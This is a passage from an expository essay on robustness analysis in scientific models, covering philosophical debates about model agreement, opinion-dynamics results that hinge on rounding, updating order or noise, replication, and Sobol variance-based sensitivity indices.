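Agreement is most convincing when the routes to a result are independent, as Wimsatt stressed. Orzack and Sober argued that models do not meet this condition. Competing models of the same thing cannot be logically independent, because if one is true, the others are false. For example, a person's susceptibility cannot be both 0.3 and 0.6. The models also share assumptions by design, so their agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" rather than a fact about the world. Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

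Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that only the models' false assumptions need to be independent. In Krugman's model of industry, the melting shipments and the linear cost that later replaced them both make transport more expensive over longer distances. That assumption is realistic and belongs to the core. The two versions differ in the false details they add, and those details are independent if nobody has a prior reason to expect them to affect the result in the same way.

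Odenbaugh and Alexandrova doubt that modellers achieve even this, because modellers take their alternatives from a standard toolbox and may select those that preserve a favoured theorem. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that other researchers have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. They admit they do not know whether publication favours robust results, but they would bet that it does not. Their answer is therefore a guess about how scientists behave, and it is least reassuring for new topics on which few groups have published.

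They are more sympathetic to the worry that a whole field may share one framework. They write that robustness analysis cannot bring a field closer to the mechanism if its members never question their core assumptions. A change of framework, such as Weisberg and Reisman's move from equations for populations to simulated animals, replaces most of the false assumptions made for convenience at once, but it introduces new ones that also need checking.

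### How much a shared assumption matters

Suppose a modeller thinks it equally likely that a claim is true or false, for example the claim that a popular AI assistant will narrow the range of opinions in a country. Three models all yield this result. Each had a probability of 0.9 of doing so if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. If the models are independent, given the truth or falsity of the claim, Bayes' theorem gives the claim a new probability of

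$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.5^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.125} \approx 0.85$$

Now suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that one shared assumption decides the outcome of all three models together. In that case they amount to a single model, which yields the result with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.4, they are independent as before. The probability that all three yield the result is then:

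$$\text{if the claim is true:}\quad 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.729 \approx 0.832$$
$$\text{if the claim is false:}\quad 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.350$$

The new probability of the claim is 0.832 / (0.832 + 0.350), or about 0.70. One model alone would have raised it to 0.64, so the other two add 0.06. If all three were independent, the other two would add 0.21. The table extends the calculation to larger families.

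| Number of models that agree | Claim's probability if the models are independent | Claim's probability if a shared assumption decides with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.69 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.66 |

In the last column, the probability peaks at 0.71 and then falls. Even if the claim were true, ten independent models would all yield the result only about 35% of the time. When ten do agree, it is more likely that the shared assumption determined the outcome, and the probability that it did rises from 0.6 to 0.86. Their agreement is then only slightly stronger evidence than one model's result.

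The fall depends on how likely each model is to yield the result when the claim is true. If every model were certain to yield it in that case, the probability would keep rising with each new model but never exceed 0.77. The probability has an upper limit in both versions because adding models that contain the shared assumption does not test that assumption.

The inputs to this calculation are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them. A pollster can calculate a margin of error after drawing people at random from a known population, but modellers do not draw models at random, nobody can list the possible models, and researchers often build new models by modifying old ones. If nine models out of ten agree, it does not follow that the result has a 90% chance of being true. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012), the philosopher James Justus objected that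 robustness lacks a statistical basis.

Agreement might still be informative without yielding a number. Wüthrich (2017), in *Robustness, Evidence, and Uncertainty*, argues that it can be, even if the available models cover only some of the possibilities or agree only in part. He cites the IPCC, which treats agreement among climate models as one of several reasons for confidence. For example, the panel judged that monsoons were likely to strengthen because the models agreed and there was evidence that they had become better at reproducing observed monsoons.

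### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to define the variety that robustness needs. He proposes instead that a new model helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier models' agreement. For example, if the rival explanation is that a result comes from one unrealistic assumption, the result should disappear when a modeller replaces that assumption. If it remains, the rival explanation is wrong.

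A modeller who has found consensus in several averaging models, and does not know that there is a general proof, might consider three explanations: attraction between people (probability 0.5), the assumption that people move in exact proportion to distance (0.3), and the assumption that everyone updates at the same instant (0.2). If she finds consensus again on a different network, or on a hundred more, these probabilities stay the same because all three explanations predicted it.

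Next, she replaces proportional movement with another form of attraction, and consensus still appears. This rules out proportional movement as the explanation, which had a probability of 0.3. The probability of attraction rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and that of simultaneous updating to about 0.29. She has therefore learned more from one well-chosen model than from a hundred that kept both suspect assumptions. However, the method cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has thought to put on her list.

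Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that Schupbach's formal version assumes the new model is almost certain to reproduce the result if the favoured explanation is correct. A modeller can be that sure in advance only if she already expects the change to make no difference, in which case she learns little from making it. The most informative tests replace assumptions whose importance is still in doubt.

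### The objection that model results are a matter of logic

Once a modeller has set a model's assumptions, and the random numbers if it is a simulation, its output follows by logic. It is then unclear what it means for a model to yield a result "with probability 0.9". According to Lehtinen, a 2025 paper by McLoone, Orzack and Sober turns this into an objection to existing accounts of confirmation by robustness. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth $T$ a probability of 1, and learning something that was already certain cannot change the probability of a hypothesis $H$:

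$$P(T) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P(H \mid T) = P(H)$$

If a set of assumptions implies a result, that implication is a logical truth, so discovering it should not change any other probability.

The 0.9 and 0.5 in the calculation can therefore only describe the modeller's uncertainty about what the models imply. Lehtinen accepts this and builds his reply on it. Standard theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every assumption. Real modellers do not, and when they derive a result they learn something. He proposes two rules for revising their beliefs:

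- If modellers derive a result from a new set of assumptions, they may become more confident that each assumption in the set is needed for it.
- If they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should become less confident that this assumption is needed, or conclude that it is not.

He applies the rules to the Volterra principle. The original model assumed that prey cannot hide from predators, but later modellers derived the principle from models in which prey can hide. This ruled out the prey's inability to hide as what produces the principle, and made it more likely that the link between the two populations is essential. The second rule prevents modellers from claiming support for irrelevant assumptions. The first rule alone seems to let a modeller add the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese, derive the principle again, and claim that the result supports the assumption.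 The second rule excludes this because the principle had been derived without that assumption.

Lehtinen's reply defends a narrower version of the argument for confirmation. Modellers learn which assumptions a result depends on, which he calls a non-empirical gain. This gain disappears once someone has a complete proof. For anyone who knows the proof that averaging leads to consensus, another averaging simulation with the same outcome adds nothing. Agent-based models often have no such proof, and researchers have to run them to find out what they imply, so the uncertainty Lehtinen describes applies to them.

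### What a failure of robustness shows

Negative results avoid most of these difficulties. A single model that contains the core but lacks the result proves that the core alone does not imply the result, whether or not the models are independent. Agreement among models, however widespread, cannot prove that the core alone does imply it unless the models cover every alternative. If the model that lacks the result differs in only one assumption from an earlier model that had it, the earlier result depended on that assumption, at least in combination with the others.

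Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen describe an example from simulations of scientific communities. In a model by Kevin Zollman, scientists who share less information can be more likely to settle on the better of two theories. Several models of another type produced results consistent with his findings. AnneMarie Borg and her co-authors then built a model in which scientists exchange arguments, and it did not reproduce Zollman's findings. Borg's team traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helped specify the kind of research to which his findings apply.

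Some failures of robustness are harmless. *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?* (Fuller, 2025) discusses a contrast drawn by the philosopher James Woodward. Newton's law of gravity predicts the planets' orbits correctly only if the force falls with the square of the distance. This is no objection to the law, because a great deal of evidence supports that exponent and it is the same everywhere. Economists' models of social preferences, such as a concern for fairness, are also sensitive to a few numbers. This sensitivity is a problem, because no evidence favours the chosen values over others, and the true values probably differ between people and situations. Susceptibility and the confidence bound in opinion models look more like these numbers than like Newton's exponent.

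Fuller adds that a modeller's reason for making an assumption does not determine whether a failure of robustness matters. Ecologists often treat the number of animals as continuous because it simplifies the mathematics, but animals come in whole numbers. If a model with whole numbers gives a different result, the modeller should prefer that model. Similarly, if a model of a yes-or-no referendum produces consensus when opinions lie on a continuous scale but lasting division when there are only two options, the two-option version describes the vote better.

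A theorem that fails under realistic conditions can also serve as a baseline. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite the first theorem of welfare economics, which states that under certain conditions a market reaches a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The conditions exclude pollution, public goods such as lighthouses, and incomplete information. Even economists who developed the mathematics behind the theorem conclude from it that real markets are inefficient, and they use it to identify which features of a market cause the inefficiency. The consensus theorem can be used the same way for opinions. If a town's residents still disagree after influencing one another for years, convergence is very slow or at least one of the theorem's conditions fails there, and researchers can look for the one that fails.

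## Results that turned out to depend on one assumption

Modellers have traced each of a number of published and unpublished results to a single assumption, sometimes one they did not know they had made. The assumption may be as superficial as how a computer rounds numbers or as basic as how people influence one another. If the program did not compute the model its author described, the result was an error. If the program was correct but the result depended on an assumption made for convenience, the result was an artifact. In other cases, the assumption was a real condition, and the result holds wherever that condition is met.

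### Rounding

A bounded confidence model checks at every step whether two opinions are further apart than the bound. Most programs do this in double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in binary to about 16 significant decimal digits. The number 0.2 has infinitely many binary digits, so the computer stores an approximation. With a bound of 0.2, it calculates 0.6 − 0.4 as 0.19999999999999996, which is within the bound, and 0.8 − 0.6 as 0.20000000000000007, which is outside it. *Errors and artefacts in agent based modelling* (Galán, 2009) lists floating-point arithmetic among the assumptions that even a model's developer may be unaware of.

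*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) shows how rounding error can change a model's outcome. Its example has six voters with opinions at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, who influence each other only if their opinions are at most 0.2 apart. The starting opinions are symmetrical, and with exact fractions the outcome is too. In a Delphi program, however, 0.6 and 0.4 counted as too far apart, which broke the symmetry after one step. In standard double precision, 0.8 and 0.6 count as too far apart instead, so the top two voters meet at 0.9 and the others never influence them again. After the first step, the voters at 0.2 and 0.4 are still exactly 0.2 apart, and whether they continue to influence each other depends on the order in which the program adds up opinions when averaging them.

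| Calculation | Final opinions of the six voters |
|---|---|
| Exact fractions | Three at 0.334, three at 0.666 |
| Double precision, adding from the lowest opinion to the highest | Two at 0.15, two at 0.45, two at 0.90 |
| Double precision, adding from the highest opinion to the lowest | Four at 0.30, two at 0.90 |

Hegselmann and his co-authors found this problem in their own work. Their model had 11 voters with a bound of 0.15 and a campaigner who states one opinion per period, and they looked for the ten statements that would move the most voters to opinions between 0.375 and 0.625. Their program found a campaign that seemed to win 10 voters, but the same campaign won 4 in exact arithmetic.

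Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2003), in *The Ghost in the Model (and other effects of floating point arithmetic)*, describe a land-use model in which a rounding error broke the programmer's assumption that an owner forced to sell could never afford a neighbour's land. Each year, landowners either gain 0.4 or lose 0.6, depending on how they use their land, and anyone in debt must sell. One owner gained 15 times and lost 10 times, so their wealth should have been exactly zero, but the computer calculated it as −0.000000000000000222 and forced a sale at the fixed price of 10,000. The debt was too small to register when the program added it to the price, so the owner had exactly 10,000, enough to buy a neighbour's land. The program had already removed the owner from its list of active owners, so the owner became a "ghost" that held land but never made another decision or went bankrupt again.

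Ghosts also biased the model as a whole. When every owner chose at random between the two uses, both should have stayed about equally common, but the profitable use gradually declined as more ghosts occupied land stuck in the unprofitable use.

These are plain errors, because the programs did not compute the models their authors had described. They seem to have done little harm to the literature so far. Polhill and his co-authors had not used the settings prone to these errors in their published work, and Hegselmann and his co-authors found no evidence that any published conclusion about bounded confidence was an artifact of rounding. Evenly spaced starting opinions carry the most risk. If opinions start at random, the probability that two differ by exactly the confidence bound is zero.

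### Values between the ones tested

Exact arithmetic also helped to expose a mistake in the standard account of bounded confidence. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, asked when discussion leads to consensus, polarization or fragmentation. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writes that their analysis suggested smooth transitions as the confidence bound grows, but that the transitions are actually "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". A group can reach consensus at one bound and fail to reach it at a larger one. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, had already found that consensus gave way to polarization and then returned for a while as he lowered the bound.

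Seven people are enough to produce the effect. Suppose their opinions start at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and everyone repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions within the bound, including their own. The longer scale makes no difference, because *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (Molignini, 2025) proved that stretching the opinions and the bound by the same factor leaves the process unchanged.

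| Confidence bound | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Three groups, at 1.68, 3 and 4.32 |
| 1.08 | Consensus at 3 |
| 1.10 | Three groups, at 1.57, 3 and 4.43 |
| 1.20 | Consensus at 3 |
| 1.26 | Three groups, at 1.45, 3 and 4.55 |
| 1.30 | Consensus at 3 |

Whether the group reaches consensus depends on whether the person who started at 2 stays within range of the person in the middle. With a bound of 1.10, the person who started at 0 comes within range of the person who started at 2 after three steps and pulls them down to 1.83, which is 1.17 from the middle and out of range. With a bound of 1.08, the same contact happens one step later, when the person who started at 2 has moved a little closer to the middle. The pull then takes them only to 1.92, which is 1.077 from the middle and just within range. They still link the middle to the people further out, and everyone eventually agrees.

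A modeller who tried only 1.00 and 1.10 would find three groups both times and might assume the same for every value in between. Hegselmann's method avoids this mistake by running the model with one bound and finding the smallest distance that was ever out of range. In the example with a bound of 1.00, that distance is about 1.077, so any bound between 1.00 and that distance gives the same run. The method then sets the bound to that distance and repeats the process. Molignini proved that the resulting list of bounds is always finite for a given starting distribution. The method needs exact arithmetic because each new bound equals a distance that occurs in the run, and rounding can put that distance on the wrong side of the bound.

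In this case, Hegselmann and Krause drew a wrong conclusion about their model. The flips in the table show that testing a handful of values cannot establish that a result is robust to a parameter. The flips can't be used to predict how seven real people would behave, because nobody's confidence bound is precise to the second decimal.

### The order of updating

Two agents who copy each other swap opinions forever if they act together, much as Ann, Ben and Cara did at $\mu = 1$, and agree after one step if they take turns. More generally, if each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other, a step multiplies the signed gap between them by

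$$1 - 2\mu \ \text{ if both move at once}, \qquad 1 - \mu \ \text{ if only one moves}.$$

At $\mu = 1$, the first factor is −1, so the gap changes direction without shrinking. At $\mu = 0.9$, it is −0.8, so the two agents still change places, but the gap shrinks by a fifth each time. Endless swapping therefore requires complete copying, which is an extreme case on a continuous opinion scale but normal when agents choose between distinct options, because they cannot move part of the way.

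The best-known dispute about updating order concerns a model in which players either cooperate or defect. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. After every round, all players simultaneously adopted the strategy of whoever had scored highest in their neighbourhood. Cooperation survived in constantly shifting fractal patterns.

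Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the experiment on a grid of 99 by 99 players and changed only the order of updating. When players updated one at a time, cooperation died out. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024), a replication of another grid model, recounts that every player soon became a defector and the intricate patterns gave way to a single colour. Huberman and Glance argued that a simulation of a system without a global clock should not update everyone at once. They also argued that delays in the information real players receive do not justify simultaneous updating, because delays can produce complicated behaviour of their own but are not generally equivalent to updating everyone at once.

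The fractal patterns were therefore an artifact for players without a common clock, but this does not show that cooperation in general is an artifact of simultaneous updating. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) points out that Huberman and Glance examined only one game. Other researchers found that updating players one at a time can either increase or reduce cooperation in snowdrift games, where a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

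Simultaneous updating can also be realistic, as when a species breeds once a year and each generation replaces the last. Between the two extremes, a modeller can let each agent update with a certain probability at every step. According to *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), a survey of grid models without simultaneous updating, Grilo and Correia used this method to study many degrees of synchrony in such games.

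### Noise

Under strict bounded confidence, two groups whose opinions are too far apart have no influence on each other. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, tested what happens if they have a very small influence instead. With a bound of 0.15, the original model produced several stable groups. When each person had a 0.001 probability per step of taking a particular out-of-range opinion into account, the groups merged and the population reached consensus.

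A rough calculation shows why such a small probability is enough. Suppose there are two camps of 500 people each, with opinions at 0.25 and 0.75. On average, each person hears one opponent every two steps and averages that opinion with about 500 from their own camp, so each camp moves about 0.1% of the gap towards the other per step. Nothing in the model opposes this movement, so the gap halves in about 350 steps and falls to 0.15 after about 600, when the camps come within each other's bound and merge.

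Another kind of randomness reverses the outcome again. Kurahashi-Nakamura and his co-authors gave each of 1,000 people a 0.1 probability per step of switching to a random opinion from anywhere on the scale. Groups now persisted even though people occasionally listened to distant opinions. Each group keeps losing members to random changes, but it also gains people whose new opinions fall nearby, and if a group dies out, another can form. When the probability of switching rose to 0.5, influence was too weak to hold any group together.

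The type of noise matters as well as its amount. In a model by Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010), people's opinions change by small random amounts instead of jumping to new values. Nobody leaves their group this way, but whole groups drift. Kurahashi-Nakamura and co-authors explain that under bounded confidence, drifting groups eventually come close enough to merge, and the population ends in consensus.

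| Change to strict bounded confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None, with a bound of 0.15 | Several stable groups |
| Probability of 0.001 of hearing an out-of-range opinion | Consensus |
| The same, plus random replacement with a probability of 0.1 | Several lasting groups |
| Small random shifts of opinion | Consensus |

Lasting disagreement in the original model therefore depended on agents completely ignoring distant opinions, an assumption Kurahashi-Nakamura and his co-authors call extreme and unrealistic. The version with random replacement fits organizations in which people leave and newcomers with unrelated opinions take their places. It fits less well if the noise represents a wish to be different or influence from outside the group. Choosing between these versions requires evidence about how people deviate from the rule, and there is too little of it, according to the paper.

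The same paper identifies an artifact in its own results. In a version where the probability of influence falls gradually with distance, some populations were still divided after 5,000 steps. The authors suspected that these divisions were temporary and that the computer was rounding some very small probabilities down to zero. They ran 20 more simulations without a time limit, and all of them reached consensus, after about 30,000 steps on average. To check that the groups in the version with random replacement were not also divisions that had yet to disappear, they started that version from complete agreement at 0.5, and groups still formed.

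### Hard and easy scientific problems

In Kevin Zollman's model, mentioned earlier, less communication can help scientists choose the better of two theories. Scientists test the theory that currently looks better and share their results with their contacts. A run of unlucky results can make the better theory look worse. If all the scientists see these results at once, they may all abandon the theory, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With fewer links, some scientists don't see the results and keep testing the theory.

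Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor re-examined the model in 2017 with a wider range of parameter values. They found that less communication helped only in a small part of that range, where the problem is hard because the community is small, each test yields little data, or the two theories are almost equally good.

A sparse network can protect people from misleading results, but such results become rarer as the difference between the options grows. Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%. In a trial with 100 patients, the new treatment has about a 38% chance of curing fewer than 50. If its cure rate is 60%, that chance is only about 2%. A sparse network then has few misleading results to contain, and more communication spreads the correct answer faster.

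Frey and Šešelja changed the form of the model instead of its parameters. One of their changes, according to Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, was to add the inertia described earlier. Like missing links, inertia keeps people testing a theory after a run of bad luck, so a community with inertia should need missing links less.

Both re-examinations showed that Zollman's result holds only if early evidence is misleading often enough for caution to help. Neither found a mistake in his program. The result becomes wrong only if someone reads it as general advice to scientists to communicate less. Applying it to a particular field would require estimating how hard that field's problems are.

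### Theories of influence

Mäs and Bischofberger found in 2015 that whether online personalization polarizes users depends on the rule by which users update their opinions, and Keijzer and Mäs later showed the same. Personalization increases polarization under argument exchange but reduces it under repulsion.

Knowing that people reject distant opinions isn't enough to predict whether more exposure to like-minded people will increase or reduce polarization. In an abstract for *Stochastic Processes of Opinion Formation* (2023), a tutorial session of the German Physical Society (DPG), Mäs, Flache and two co-authors consider models in which people move towards some opinions and away from others. They report that more exposure to like-minded people sometimes increases polarization in these models. More attraction between people can also increase it, although attraction on its own reduces differences.

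An example with two people shows one way personalization can have either effect under a single rule. Suppose contact moves two people's opinions closer together if they are less than 0.5 apart and further apart otherwise, and personalization prevents all contact between them.

| Starting opinions | Final gap with contact | Final gap without contact | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | More disagreement |
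| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1, the full scale | 0.6 | Less disagreement |

In the first row, personalization separates people who would have come to agree, while in the second it separates people who would have driven each other to the extremes. To forecast its effect, one therefore needs to know the influence rule, the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion, and the initial distribution of opinions.

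The different updating rules are rival theories of the same users, so neither prediction is an error or an artifact. Comparing the rules shows that a platform or a regulator would need to find out which rule users follow before claiming that personalization polarizes them. The comparison also refutes the claim that social influence in itself makes personalization harmful.

### Repeating a simulation as a test

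Most of these discoveries came from someone rebuilding or altering an existing model. How much a repetition reveals depends on what it changes. Running the original code again on the same machine with the same random numbers normally gives the same output, including any errors. Changing only the machine may change the output. Polhill and his co-authors counted the 25-year histories in their land use model that should end with a wealth of exactly zero but leave a tiny debt that could create a ghost. They found 97,536 on a Sun workstation and 27,144 on a PC with an Intel processor, which carried extra digits in its calculations.

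Writing new code from a model's published equations tests more than rerunning the original code. In the journal version of *The Ghost in the Model* (2005), Polhill and his co-authors made two small changes to a well-known artificial stock market. One version calculated $A/B - C/B$ instead of $(A - C)/B$, and the other added up the traders' demands in reverse order. Neither change would matter in exact arithmetic. To six decimal places, the first version's output matched the original's until step 1,926 and the second's until step 2,007. The equations alone are therefore not enough to reproduce the market's exact history. In their earlier paper, which used older code, the market's well-known statistical properties seemed unaffected when judged by eye. A replication of such a model should aim to reproduce those properties and cannot be expected to match every price.

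Published descriptions also leave out decisions that matter more than rounding. The survey of asynchronous grid models notes that authors often use asynchronous updating without mentioning it. Someone who re-implements such a model has to guess the updating scheme, and if the new program gives a different result, that guess is one of the first things to check.

A successful replication is harder to interpret than a failed one, because a program that follows the original description repeats every assumption in it. Fifty independent programs for strict bounded confidence would all produce stable groups at a bound of 0.15. Their agreement would rule out programming errors but would not reveal that the groups depend on agents completely ignoring distant opinions. Huberman and Glance learned more from one program because they deliberately changed an assumption that Nowak and May had treated as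 a detail.

*Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2026) rules out rounding error as the cause of a difference between two populations. In both, some people adopt the weighted average of the opinions they hear and others adopt the weighted median. The populations had the same network and starting opinions, but only one came close enough to agreement to count as consensus, which required the spread of opinions to fall to 0.0001 of its starting value. The other, which had ten averaging members, did not. The researchers replayed both for 2,000 steps in a separate program with 50-digit arithmetic, and the difference remained. The second population had a spread of about 0.0005, far larger than any rounding error. The replay could not show whether that population would eventually reach consensus, because a slow approach to agreement and a permanent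 division can look the same after 2,000 steps.

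## Sobol indices: dividing a model's variance among its inputs

Most of the findings described so far came from changing one assumption and comparing the results. When the inputs are numbers, this can show that a prediction depends on, say, people's susceptibility, but not how much of the prediction's uncertainty comes from susceptibility, how much from the AI share, and how much from the two in combination. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', express each of these contributions as a share of the output's variance. They are the standard tool of global sensitivity analysis.

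### Why changing one input at a time misses interactions

An AI's direct weight in a person's new opinion is $a \times s$, the AI share times the person's susceptibility. If a modeller starts from $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, the weight is 0.25, and raising either input to 1 adds 0.25. Adding the two effects would give a weight of 0.75 when both inputs are raised, but the true weight is 1. The missing 0.25 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If the modeller starts from $a = 0$ and $s = 0$ instead, changing either input alone has no effect, so both seem irrelevant.

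This method also leaves most combinations of inputs untested. Suppose every input ranges from 0 to 1 and the modeller starts with all of them at 0.5. The combinations reached by changing one input at a time then all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of all combinations. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of the square. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the cube. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing models used in policy, makes the same objection.

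One-at-a-time analysis is still common. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) write in *sensobol*, an article about a software package for computing Sobol indices, that most studies still prefer it. They suggest that some researchers lack the skills for a global analysis or have never heard of one. Others may avoid global analysis because it can reveal so much uncertainty that the model becomes useless for policy. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, shows that the balance varies by field. It found 8 one-at-a-time analyses and 5 global ones among 18 papers in economics and finance, and 22 one-at-a-time analyses and 31 global ones among 78 papers in environmental science.

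### Splitting the variance

Let $Y = f(X_1, \ldots, X_k)$ be the output of a model with $k$ uncertain inputs. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution and assumes that the inputs are independent, so that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. The variance $V(Y)$, the average squared distance of the output from its mean, measures how much the output varies when all inputs vary at once.

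With two inputs, the output splits into four parts:

$$Y = f_0 + f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + f_{12}(X_1, X_2)$$

Here $f_0$ is the mean output $E(Y)$. The part $f_1 = E(Y \mid X_1) - f_0$ is the effect of $X_1$ alone. It is the average output over all values of $X_2$ with $X_1$ held at one value, minus the overall mean. The part $f_2$ is defined the same way for $X_2$, and the remainder, $f_{12}$, is the interaction.

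The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of parts. In this case every covariance is zero. The parts $f_1$ and $f_2$ depend on different, independent inputs. The interaction $f_{12}$ averages zero at every fixed value of $X_1$, because $f_1$ already contains the average effect of that value, so $f_{12}$ is uncorrelated with $f_1$. The same argument applies to $f_2$. The variance therefore divides exactly:

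$$V(Y) = V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}$$

With more inputs, the same reasoning gives one term for each input, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on:

$$V(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \ldots + V_{12 \ldots k}$$

If the inputs are not independent, $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be correlated, and part of the variance no longer belongs to either input.

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that it causes alone:

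$$S_i = \frac{V\bigl[E(Y \mid X_i)\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

Ten inputs produce 1,023 terms, too many to estimate one by one. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli therefore proposed the total-order index in 1996, which collects every term that involves a given input. With $X_{\sim i}$ for all inputs except $X_i$, it is:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{E\bigl[V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{V(Y)}$$

The numerator is the output variance that remains when all inputs except $X_i$ are fixed, averaged over the values the others can take. With three inputs, for example, $S_{T_1} = S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$. The difference between an input's total-order and first-order indices is the share of the output variance due to its interactions with other inputs. First-order indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions. Total-order indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs is counted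 in the index of each.

### The indices for one round of influence

Suppose nobody knows anything about the AI share or people's susceptibility, so that $a$ and $s$ are independent and equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The output is the AI's weight after one round, $Y = as$. Its mean and variance are:

$$E(Y) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 as \, da \, ds = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad E(Y^2) = \int_0^1 a^2 \, da \int_0^1 s^2 \, ds = \frac{1}{9}$$

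$$V(Y) = \frac{1}{9} - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{7}{144}$$

For the first-order index of the AI share, hold $a$ fixed and average over $s$, then take the variance of the result as $a$ varies:

$$E(Y \mid a) = \int_0^1 as \, ds = \frac{a}{2}, \qquad V_a = \int_0^1 \frac{a^2}{4} \, da - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{1}{48} = \frac{3}{144}$$

So $S_a = 3/7$. Swapping $a$ and $s$ does not change the model, so $S_s$ is also $3/7$, and the remaining $1/7$ comes from their interaction. Each total-order index is therefore $3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7$. We can check this for $a$ from the definition. With $s$ fixed, the variance of $as$ is $s^2/12$, which averages $1/36 = 4/144$ over $s$, or $4/7$ of the total variance of $7/144$.

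### What to measure and what to fix

First-order indices help researchers decide which input to measure better, a use that Puy and colleagues call factor prioritization. Learning the true value of $s$ would reduce the variance of the AI's one-round weight by $3/7$ on average, taken over all the values $s$ might have. But some values would increase the variance. If the true susceptibility turned out to be 1, the weight would equal $a$, whose variance is $12/144$, more than the original $7/144$.

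Total-order indices help researchers decide which inputs they can hold constant, a step called factor fixing. If an input's total-order index is close to zero, the modeller can fix the input at any value in its range with little effect on the output. A first-order index of zero does not justify this, because the input may still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

Both indices rely on the variance, which Puy and colleagues note may describe uncertainty poorly if the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. An opinion model that ends either in consensus or in two distant camps has such an output, and its average level of disagreement may hardly ever occur.

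### Estimating the indices by simulation

Most models are too complicated for integrals like those above, so researchers estimate the indices from many runs. The obvious method would fix an input at 1,000 values in turn and run the model 1,000 times for each, which takes 10 million runs for ten inputs. The usual method needs far fewer because it reuses the same runs for several indices:

1. Choose a number of rows $N$ and generate a table of $N$ rows and $2k$ columns, filled with random values or with quasi-random ones, which cover the range more evenly. The left half is matrix $A$ and the right half is matrix $B$. Each row of either matrix is a complete set of inputs.
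2. For each input $i$, copy $A$ and replace column $i$ with the same column of $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model once for every row of $A$, of $B$ and of each of the $k$ mixed matrices.
4. Estimate $V(Y)$ from the outputs of $A$ and $B$.
5. Calculate the two indices for each input, with $v$ as the row number:

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v \bigl[f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v\bigr]}{V(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{v=1}^{N} \bigl[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\bigr]^2}{V(Y)}$$

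The left formula is Saltelli's estimator. The matrices $B$ and $A_B^{(i)}$ share only the values of input $i$, so their outputs vary together only through that input's effect. Subtracting the output of $A$, which shares no values with $B$, removes the part of the product that comes from the mean. The right formula is Jansen's. The matrices $A$ and $A_B^{(i)}$ differ only in input $i$, so any difference between their outputs is due to that input, either directly or through its interactions with other inputs.

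For the model $Y = as$, one row could look like this:

| Matrix | $a$ | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| $B$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| $A$ with $a$ from $B$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| $A$ with $s$ from $B$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

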